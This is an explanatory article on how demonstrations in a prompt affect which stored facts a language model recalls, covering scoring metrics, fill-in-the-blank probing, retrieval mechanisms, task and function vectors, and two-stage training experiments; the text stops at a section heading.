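# How demonstrations in the prompt change which memorised facts a language model recalls

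## Stored facts, prompts and demonstrations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer many factual questions without looking them up, because training stores facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Whether the model recalls a particular fact depends partly on the prompt, the text that the user supplies. For example, a model may correctly complete a sentence about a composer's birthplace but give the wrong birthplace when the prompt is a question. Demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question, can also change the answer.

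A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it did but the prompt failed to bring it out.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end.

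Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to its probability, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, and values below 1 favour the leading token. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy.

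Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely answer, because an answer may have several tokens and greedy decoding maximises only the probability of the next one, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "San" and 0.3 to "Boston" as the first token of a birthplace, and after "San" gives 0.4 to "Diego" and less to any other token. Greedy decoding produces San Diego, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although Boston has a probability of 0.3. This is one reason Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, doubt that a single generated answer can show what a model knows.

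### How facts come to be in the weights

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows. Jurafsky and Martin give the example sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". Training on such sentences makes "Virginia" more likely after the words before it. Nobody enters the fact directly, and the trained model contains no table of books and authors.

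Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, wrote that their model spread its knowledge over its parameters "in an inexplicable way", and that the training objective did not guarantee that it would learn any given fact. Later work has explained parts of how a model retrieves a fact, but the practical way to find out what a model stores is still to test it one fact at a time.

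The facts clearly come from the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on anonymised text with matching models trained on ordinary text. On LAMA, a test made of factual statements with a blank to fill, the ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7%, and the matching model trained on anonymised text scored 3.9%. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested models whose training data is open to inspection. These models did better on questions whose answers appear in the data, and the larger ones answered more questions overall.

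Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then usually train it further on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Chatbots use instruction-tuned models, but much of the research on stored facts used base models.

### Prompts and demonstrations

A closed-book question must be answered from the model's weights, without documents or search. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term by analogy with a student who has to memorise the material before an exam. The request form is the wording and layout used to request a fact. A statement to complete, a question and an unfinished entry in a list of names and cities are three request forms for a person's birthplace.

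A demonstration is a solved example, a question with its answer, placed in the prompt before the question being asked. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, few-shot prompting uses about 1 to 10, and many-shot prompting uses dozens to hundreds. Older papers divide these categories differently. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 and made the vocabulary standard, typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations and called this "few-shot". *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition. The prompt holds a set *C* of *k* question-answer pairs, with or without an instruction, followed by the new question *x*. The model's prediction is the candidate answer *y* that scores highest given *C* and *x*.

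Demonstrations change the text from which the model computes its probabilities, but not its weights. If a model gives a person's correct birthplace after three demonstrations about other people, it did not learn that birthplace from the demonstrations. The birthplace was already stored in the weights, or the model inferred it from other stored information, or it guessed correctly.

### Ways of scoring an answer

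Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Base models do badly on it because they tend to keep generating text after the answer. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore added a score named Contains, which requires only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the output.

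The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. On their 2,000 hand-checked questions, the base model LLaMA-7B scored 14.65% by exact match with no demonstrations and 33.25% with one. By Contains, the same two runs scored 35.20% and 34.15%. The demonstration more than doubled the exact-match score but slightly lowered the Contains score, so it mostly changed the format of the answers.

Both scores are sometimes wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and found 20 that differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 where the list of reference answers was incomplete, and 17 to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Contains would accept "April 15th" where the reference is "April 15", but would still reject "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" where it is "Kate Mulgrew". Contains can also be too generous. In *Towards Reliable Latent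 Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) prompted the model Llama 2 7B with "Peter Grünberg was born in", and it continued with "Munich in 1939". Contains credits the model with the physicist's birth year even though the city is wrong (he was born in Plzeň). Some recent studies, including *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), use a second language model to judge the answers.

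A tester who can read the model's probabilities need not generate anything. The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Long answers score low on this measure because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also computed a version that takes the *n*-th root, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer.

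Wu and colleagues used answer probabilities to build a multiple-choice test. They listed each correct answer with 99 wrong ones of the same kind, such as other birth years for a birth year, and counted the fact as known if the correct answer had the highest probability. Random guessing would score 0.01. With prompts written by people, four open models averaged 0.45 when they generated text freely and 0.71 on multiple choice. Part of that gain comes from removing the effect of answer format, but part must come from the task being easier, because the model can't choose a wrong answer that isn't on the list.

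### One fact, four prompts

In this invented example, a tester asks one model for the birthplace of Marta Wellin, a fictional composer born in Trieste. The tester asks in four ways, using greedy decoding each time.

| Request | Text given to the model | Output | Exact match | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to complete | Marta Wellin was born in | Trieste in 1871, the daughter of a shipwright | wrong | right |
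| Bare question | Where was Marta Wellin born? | Vienna | wrong | wrong |
| Question after three true demonstrations | Where was Mozart born? Salzburg. Where was Beethoven born? Bonn. Where was Brahms born? Hamburg. Where was Marta Wellin born? | Trieste | right | right |
| Question after three false demonstrations | Where was Mozart born? Lisbon. Where was Beethoven born? Oslo. Where was Brahms born? Athens. Where was Marta Wellin born? | Madrid | wrong | wrong |

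Three claims about this model are easily confused: that it stores the fact, that it can recall the fact under some prompt, and that it recalls the fact under the prompt people use. The two outputs with Trieste are good evidence for the first claim, since Trieste appears in none of the prompts and a model that was guessing would more plausibly name Vienna. The table shows the second claim directly, but a tester who had tried only the bare question and the false demonstrations would have seen no recall and might have reported the fact as missing. The third claim is false, because people type bare questions and the model answers the bare question with Vienna.

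A model that recalls a fact under everyday prompts can recall it under some prompt, and a model that can recall a fact under some prompt stores it, provided that the answer was not a guess. Neither implication holds in reverse. Gekhman and colleagues found questions for which a classifier reading the model's internal state ranked the right answer first, although the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33% across all the wordings tried. A wrong answer is a recall failure if the model stores the fact and an encoding failure if it does not. In the table, Vienna and Madrid are recall failures.

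Recall under one prompt is also a matter of degree. Suppose the correct answer is Trieste, but after the bare question the model assigns Vienna a probability of 0.34 and Trieste 0.29. Greedy decoding gives Vienna every time, while sampling at temperature 1 gives Trieste in about three runs out of ten. The model would get the question right on a multiple-choice test that didn't list Vienna as an option.

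### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the lower bound

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA, the test on which the anonymised models did so badly, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and for most of the test wrote one sentence template per relation. The model filled the blank in "Dante was born in ___" by ranking about 21,000 tokens, and it counted as knowing the fact if it ranked the right token first.

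BERT-large, a Google model that reads the words on both sides of a blank, performed best. On some 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, its first guess was right 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations. Accuracy ranged from 74.5% where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, to 24.3% where both sides can have many. By comparison, always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%. Many of BERT-large's misses were close. The right token was among its top ten guesses for about 60% of the facts, and for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it scored Rome just above Florence, the correct answer.

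Petroni and colleagues noticed that results for some relations depended on the template, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models knew. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound. They collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, made others by translating existing templates into German and back, and chose among them using a separate set of facts. For the smaller BERT-base, the hand-written templates scored 31.1%, the best single template per relation 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates 39.6%. The score was 52.6% when a fact counted as known if any template elicited it.

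When queried for the developer of DirectX, BERT ranked Intel first with the template "is developed by" and Microsoft, the correct answer, first with "is created by". In the same model, changing "plays in" to "plays at" before a sporting position raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

The argument for a lower bound is that a success under one prompt shows that the model had the fact available, whereas a failure shows only that this prompt did not work. Further prompts can therefore add to the list of recovered facts but cannot remove any. The argument is weaker if some successes are guesses, and dozens of templates give the model dozens of chances to guess well. Wu and colleagues also object that a template can give away part of the answer, and that "is elected" does better than "has the position of" partly because it rules out professorships and other unelected posts.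 A 2021 review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, collects evidence that BERT could guess some LAMA answers from surface cues in the words, and that its accuracy dropped sharply when testers added irrelevant statements or negations.

Guessing does not explain the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter average that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so always naming the most common answer scores only 2.2%. The hand-written templates scored 22.8% on this measure, and counting a fact as recalled if any template retrieved it gave 38.0%. *AutoPrompt* (2020) then retrieved still more facts from such models with program-generated prompts.

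Fill-in-the-blank tests suit BERT better than the left-to-right models that succeeded it, which see only the words before the blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that such tests can underestimate what those later models recall. Researchers switched to questions, with or without demonstrations, but the argument that scores are only a lower bound on the facts a model has stored also applies to these tests. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, using the same weights throughout, scored 64.3% on closed-book TriviaQA quiz questions with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The prompt with no demonstrations, which scored lowest, is the most like what an ordinary user would type.

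## How a stored fact is retrieved and where demonstrations act

Demonstrations do not change a model's weights, so they must act on the computation that produces the answer. Researchers trace that computation by switching off parts of the model, or by copying activations from one run into another, and recording how the answer changes.

### Layers, positions and hidden states

The models in question are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 has 80. At every layer, the model has one hidden state for each token of the prompt. A hidden state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents the text up to and including that token. Each layer adds two things to it:

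new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. Each of its many heads assigns a weight to every position so far and takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

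In "The capital of France is", the last position holds the token "is". Information specific to France must reach that position through attention before it can affect the answer.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described recall in three steps. Information about the subject gathers at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, such as ownership or birthplace, reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention at that position then extracts the matching fact from the subject's hidden state. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

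To trace how information reaches the last position, they stopped that position from attending to chosen words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

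Meanwhile, the subject's hidden state comes to encode information associated with the subject. Researchers can convert an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities in the same way as a final one to get a rough reading of its content. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". In the upper layers of both models, close to half of the 50 top tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information comes from the MLPs. Switching them off in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut the share of these words by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

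A hidden state draws only on text up to its own position, so in a prompt that begins with the subject, this gathering of facts cannot depend on which fact is requested. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the hidden state at "Beats Music" contains no information about the words "is owned by". Demonstrations come before the subject, so they could in principle affect this step too.

Extraction then selects one of the many facts. In GPT-2, the attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. The answer token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than copy a finished answer from the subject's position.

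Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results describe successful recall. Recall could fail at any of the steps, but these experiments do not test where it does. For example, the right facts might gather at the subject while the wrong relation reaches the last position.

### The same order in newer models

The order of the steps holds in later models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. In a prompt about the capital of France, replacing the last position's hidden state with the one from a prompt about France's language changed the output from "Paris" to "French". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this worked in more than 40% of cases from layer 10 onwards. Copying the state from a prompt about Japan's capital,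 to change the output to "Tokyo", reached that rate only from layer 20. Across the four models, the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers earlier than the specific answer did.

In a further test, the copied state came from a prompt about the language of Japan. At the best layer for each model, 79–86% of the outputs were still "French" or its equivalent, and at most 11% were "Japanese" or its equivalent. So in the middle layers, the last position encodes the request for a language but little information about the original country. The country's identity is present from the start at the country's own token, where replacing the hidden state in early layers changed the answer in 90–100% of cases.

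Agarwal used eight kinds of fill-in-the-blank prompts, most of which were about grammar or vocabulary rather than facts about the world. The exact layers also differ between models.

The components that supply the facts also differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as in Geva and colleagues' experiments, but that early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their methods gave partly conflicting results, because restoring the attention output in a damaged run recovered the answer, but cutting attention out of a restored run did little harm. They attributed the mismatch to a weakness in the cutting method. In a stricter test, they set the outputs to zero, and attention again appeared more important.

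Other work has found more than one route to the same fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes primary and alternative paths through the layers of a LLaMA and a Qwen model. The models often retrieved a fact with no detectable earlier stage in which they identified the subject. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, note that several mechanisms contribute additively to an answer.

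A date in the prompt also acts by two routes. Britain had different prime ministers in 1985 and 2005, so a model asked who held the office must use the date to choose among stored facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four open models, the date partly changes the subject's hidden state and partly acts directly on the last position. For most questions, it did both. The three steps therefore outline recall well, but a model can carry them out in several ways.

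### Task vectors

The prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" does not name the relation between each country and its city. Models still complete it with "Rome", so they must derive the relation from the pairs. Hendel, Geva and Globerson showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that a single hidden state can encode the derived relation.

Their procedure used two runs. In the first, the model received the demonstrations followed by a dummy question, such as "Peru →", and they saved the hidden state at the final arrow from one middle layer. In the second, the model received only a different question, "Italy →", and they replaced the hidden state at its arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one. Only the saved state, which they named a task vector, passed between the two runs.

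Over 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that ordinary demonstrations gave. Without demonstrations or a task vector, the models reached only 10–20% of it. Four of the tasks tested factual knowledge. On two of these, a country's capital and a person's native language, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector only | Demonstrations in the prompt |
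|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, capital | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B, capital | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B, capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-J 6B, language | 2% | 82% | 82% |
| LLaMA 7B, language | 2% | 68% | 78% |
| LLaMA 13B, language | 2% | 76% | 88% |

The models had already stored most of these facts. They score low without demonstrations because "Macron →" does not specify which fact about Macron to give. The improvement from adding demonstrations therefore measures the effect of clarifying the request, and it would presumably be smaller for a question that already names the relation.

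In LLaMA 13B, converting the task vector for capitals into token probabilities gave "Paris", "capital", "cities" and "Madrid" among the top tokens, even though the word "capital" had not appeared in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues also inserted task vectors into prompts whose demonstrations showed a different task. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector overrode the demonstrations, but this test covered only letters, lists and verb forms. All the tasks had single-token answers.

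### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified which attention heads bring this information to the last position. They first shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent relation. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on properly paired prompts, and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer:

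effect of a head = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

Of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, the 10 with the largest average effect mostly attended to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for a task is the sum of these 10 heads' average outputs on that task.

Todd and colleagues added a function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network, with no demonstrations in the prompt. This raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. They counted only questions that the model could answer after ten demonstrations, so these figures give the share of the demonstrations' effect that the vector reproduces.

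GPT-J reached 83.2% on capitals. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. Adding the vector changed the continuation to Amsterdam.

To test whether a function vector simply makes every capital city more likely, Todd and colleagues constructed artificial vectors that favoured the same 100 top tokens as the real ones. For capitals, the artificial vector reached 58.1%, so raising the probability of likely answers may account for much of the effect. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real vector. The real vectors also varied, and the one for the past tense reached only 19.7%.

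One of their experiments recalled facts that demonstrations had failed to bring out. GPT-J received a list of countries and had to give the capital of the last one. With ten demonstrations of this task, it succeeded 32% of the time. Todd and colleagues then combined three function vectors from simpler tasks:

capital of last item = copy last item + capital of first item − copy first item

Adding the combined vector, with no demonstrations in the prompt, raised accuracy to 60%. Many of the missing capitals were therefore recall failures that occurred because the demonstrations had not conveyed the compound request clearly enough. However, combined vectors did worse than demonstrations on translation and antonyms.

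### How several demonstrations combine

A task vector may be a weighted sum of contributions from the separate demonstrations, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the idea on function vectors. They restricted attention so that the last position could receive information from only one demonstration and the new question, which gave a separate vector *v*ᵢ for each demonstration. They then fitted weights *w*ᵢ, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, to approximate the vector from the full prompt:

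v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The fit was close for 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Wang and colleagues inserted the reconstructed vectors into prompts without demonstrations and recovered most of the effect of the originals. If a few demonstrations already give a strong vector, more may add little, which they suggest is one reason the benefit of extra demonstrations levels off.

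The weights depend partly on position. For country-capital pairs, the relevant heads gave more attention to later demonstrations. The weights also depend on how clearly a demonstration identifies the task. In one verb-tense test, three of the ten demonstrations fitted only the intended task, and the other seven also fitted another task. The three clear ones received 32% of the attention when the model processed each demonstration in isolation, and 61% when it could use earlier demonstrations to process later ones.

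A factual demonstration can be ambiguous in the same way. "Kant → Königsberg" fits both place of birth and place of death, since Kant was born and died there, while "Mozart → Salzburg" fits only place of birth. Wang and colleagues describe ambiguous tasks involving characters and word forms, so it has yet to be shown that models favour the Mozart pair.

### A theory of in-context factual recall

Function vectors carry a relation to the last position, but these experiments do not show how a model infers the relation from the pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a model simple enough for mathematical proof.

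Their task has *n* subjects, *n* answers and a set of relations, each of which matches every subject with a different answer. To make a prompt, they pick a relation *r* and three subjects at random and write

s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, end marker

where a₁ = r(s₁) and a₂ = r(s₂). The model must output the hidden relation *r*, and then the answer a₃ = r(s₃). The prompt does not contain a₃, so the model has to take it from memory. Huang and colleagues assume that two pairs never fit more than one relation, because otherwise the prompt would not determine the answer.

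In their example, Jack was born in Boston, Alice in New York and Bob in Chicago. Jack worked in New York, Alice in Boston and Bob in San Francisco. After the prompt "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York, Bob", the correct answer is Chicago, because the first two pairs match each person with a birthplace.

The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Huang and colleagues built its MLP by hand as a memory that returns the third part of a fact (subject, relation, answer) when given any two. In the proofs, fine-tuning (further training of a model that already stores facts) changes only how much attention the model gives to each position in the prompt.

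The difficulty is that attention adds the tokens together, and the sum does not record which name stood next to which city. The same two people and two cities also fit the workplace relation, with the cities exchanged. In the built-in memory, the score of a relation depends on the total attention to each pair that the relation contains. The totals are squared and then added. With a weight of ¼ on each of the four tokens, the two relations tie:

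birthplace: (¼ + ¼)² + (¼ + ¼)² = 0.5

workplace: (¼ + ¼)² + (¼ + ¼)² = 0.5

Now suppose that Jack and Boston get 0.4 each, and Alice and New York get 0.1 each:

birthplace (Jack–Boston, Alice–New York): (0.4 + 0.4)² + (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.68

workplace (Jack–New York, Alice–Boston): (0.4 + 0.1)² + (0.1 + 0.4)² = 0.5

The correct relation scores highest. In general, its lead is proportional to (v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄), where v₁ to v₄ are the weights on the four tokens in order. The model can therefore succeed by giving both tokens in each pair the same weight and the two pairs different weights.

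Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning finds this pattern for three subjects. It first settles on equal weights, where the two relations tie, and a small random disturbance then tips it towards one pair or the other. For larger numbers of subjects, they proved that fine-tuning achieves at least 99% accuracy with high probability, and that the number of training prompts it needs grows only as a power of log *n*. The exact pattern need not appear, but one pair still gets more weight than the other. In their experiments, eight training prompts were often enough. Similar patterns appeared with three demonstrations, and with an MLP that had learned the facts by training.

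The proof explains how learning to use demonstrations can take far less data than learning the facts, but it relies on training data that names the hidden relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, this one-layer model cannot exceed an accuracy of one third. A model with many layers can combine each subject with its answer before the last position uses them, so it may not need unequal weights.

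In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on text describing 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. The filler words before an attribute indicated its type. The model learned the facts well enough to supply the right attribute in such text, but it scored close to zero when the demonstrations were subject-attribute pairs without filler words.

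After fine-tuning on bare pairs for half of the subjects, the model could also answer for the other half. Those answers were already in its weights, and it had learned to infer the attribute type from the demonstrations. Base models such as GPT-J recall capitals from bare pairs without this fine-tuning, probably because ordinary training text contains many lists and tables.

### Learning a fact without learning a way to retrieve it

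When a model fails to recall a fact requested in one wording, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or learned it well but be unable to retrieve it under that wording. An ordinary test cannot easily distinguish these cases. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguished them by training models in two stages. Their main experiments used invented countries and capitals and Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters.

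In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same amount of text, but with the same facts written in five forms: the statement, the entry "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and the command "Name the capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, each presented about eleven times as a statement.

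Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts in eight request forms. Only the plain statement had occurred in training. The figures are the percentage of capitals that each copy produced exactly, averaged over eight repetitions of the experiment:

| Request form | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
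| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

The largest difference is in the list form, "- Capital of X:", where the statement-only copy recalled 0.0% of the capitals and the other copy recalled 97.7%. Since the second stage was identical, the difference must come from the first stage, before either copy had seen the new facts. Weaker learning does not explain it, because both copies completed the plain statements almost perfectly, and Jang and colleagues found no detectable difference in the probability the two copies gave to the correct capitals. With four times as much second-stage training, the statement-only copy still scored 0.0% in the list form.

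The result was similar for currencies, populations and the founders of organisations. Birth years were a partial exception, because the statement-only copy already recalled 34.4% of them in the list form. Even after training on the five forms, recall stayed low for "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no two consecutive tokens with any form from the first stage.

### What transfers from earlier training

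The facts taught in the first stage need not be true. When Jang and colleagues matched every country in that stage with another country's capital, recall of the new, correctly taught capitals was still 63.9% in the list form and 72.4% for "The capital of X:", compared with 0.0% and 2.4% after training on statements alone. When the first stage taught currencies instead, recall was 90.0% and 98.7%.

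These figures are lower than those for five forms of true capitals, but the first-stage texts also contained fewer request forms and were not matched in length, so the difference does not measure the harm done by wrong answers. False demonstrations in a prompt differ from wrong answers in training because they do not change the weights.

When 5% of the new facts appeared in the five forms during the second stage, recall of the others in the list form rose from 0.0% to 38.1%. With 20%, it rose to 74.4%. When 5% appeared as reworded statements instead, recall reached only 0.3%.

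The words just before the answer mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's recall from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across sixteen wordings, average recall rose from 2% for those that shared one final token with the training sentence to 97% for those that shared four. Placing a 30-token passage on an unrelated subject before the request did not change which forms of the request worked. If demonstrations help such a model, the reason must be their content or form, not the mere presence of earlier text.

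### Swapping the hidden state before the answer

These results suggested that recall depends on the hidden state at the last position. Jang and colleagues ran the statement-only copy on "- Capital of X:" and replaced that state, in an early layer, with the one from "The capital of X is". Recall rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap, which put the list form's state into the statement, lowered recall from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random vector of the same size did not restore recall, and neither did a swap at the country's name.

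In terms of the three steps, the information at the subject was evidently good enough, and the problem was at the position that extracts the fact.

Replacement states from other facts also worked. At layer 4 of 24, a state from a prompt about another country restored 95.1% of the answers, and one from a prompt about a currency restored 94.6%. The answers were still capitals, which fits Agarwal's finding that the relation controls the last position only in later layers.

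In the earliest layers, the swap does little more than replace a colon with the word "is", which explains part of the effect. At layer 4, even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. By layer 6 it restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about a country still restored 70–78%.

Adding one fixed vector to different hidden states also reproduces most of the effect. Jang and colleagues computed this vector as the difference between the hidden states for two prompts that do not mention capitals, "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding it to the hidden states for the list form raised recall of capitals from 0.0% to 92.1%. A vector from the birth-year experiment gave 91.0% recall on capitals, and one from the capitals experiment gave 96.9% on birth years.

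This direction resembles a function vector in that adding either one at the last position makes a stored fact retrievable. But a function vector specifies which relation to retrieve, while this direction compensates for an unfamiliar request form. Demonstrations could plausibly do both, since they show the relation and the form together. Jang and colleagues used no demonstrations, so they did not test this.

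### A shift applied only during training

The hidden state while a model learns a fact also affects later recall. Jang and colleagues trained the statement-only copy on the usual second-stage sentences. For each sentence, they chose at random to shift the hidden state at the word before the new capital towards the average state for a list entry, a "Capital of X:" entry or a question, or to leave it unshifted. After training, they tested the model without any shifts.

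Targeted shifts raised recall for "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, while random shifts of the same size gave 10.0%. Targeted shifts also raised recall from 26.6% to 90.4% in Pythia-1.4B and from 48.2% to 99.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the Qwen model, however, random shifts alone gave 72.2%.

Jang and colleagues conclude that training ties a fact to the kind of hidden state present at the time, so a later request must produce a similar state to retrieve it. The shifts were computed from three forms other than the test form, but all four end in a colon. The experiment therefore shows transfer to a new wording with a familiar ending, but not to wordings in general.

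### How far the two-stage results reach

The models had between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the facts were largely invented, and the models learned them through fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences. Pretraining data may contain a well-known fact in many wordings, including many of the request forms missing from the statement-only copy's training. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is", shows that the form of training can restrict recall in other ways too. Jang and colleagues point out that earlier training on request forms may matter more or less in larger models, or after different pretraining or instruction tuning.

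Earlier training makes a difference among the small models. After training on statements alone, recall in the list form was 0.0% in Pythia-410M, 4.0% in Pythia-1.4B, 4.8% in Llama-3.2-1B and 60.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen also depended less on the single direction. The average difference between its hidden states for the statement and the list form restored almost all the answers, and still restored 94.4% after Jang and colleagues removed the direction from it. In Pythia-410M, the average difference restored 1.0% after the same removal.

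## What demonstrations tell the model: the answer format and the question

Demonstrations show a model how to write the answer and which relation the question is about. One example from Huang and colleagues pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then ends with Marie Curie. The two answers show that the reply should be a country's name, and the pairings suggest that the relation is nationality. If the reference answer is "Poland", exact match gives no credit for "She was Polish", which has the right relation but the wrong format. It also gives no credit for "France", where Curie worked, which is correctly formatted but probably answers a question about a different relation.

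A few-shot score can therefore rise because the demonstrations only corrected the format, or because they clarified the relation and the model recalled a fact it had failed to recall before. In the first case, the model was already recalling the fact, but the zero-shot test did not detect it.

### Task recognition and task learning

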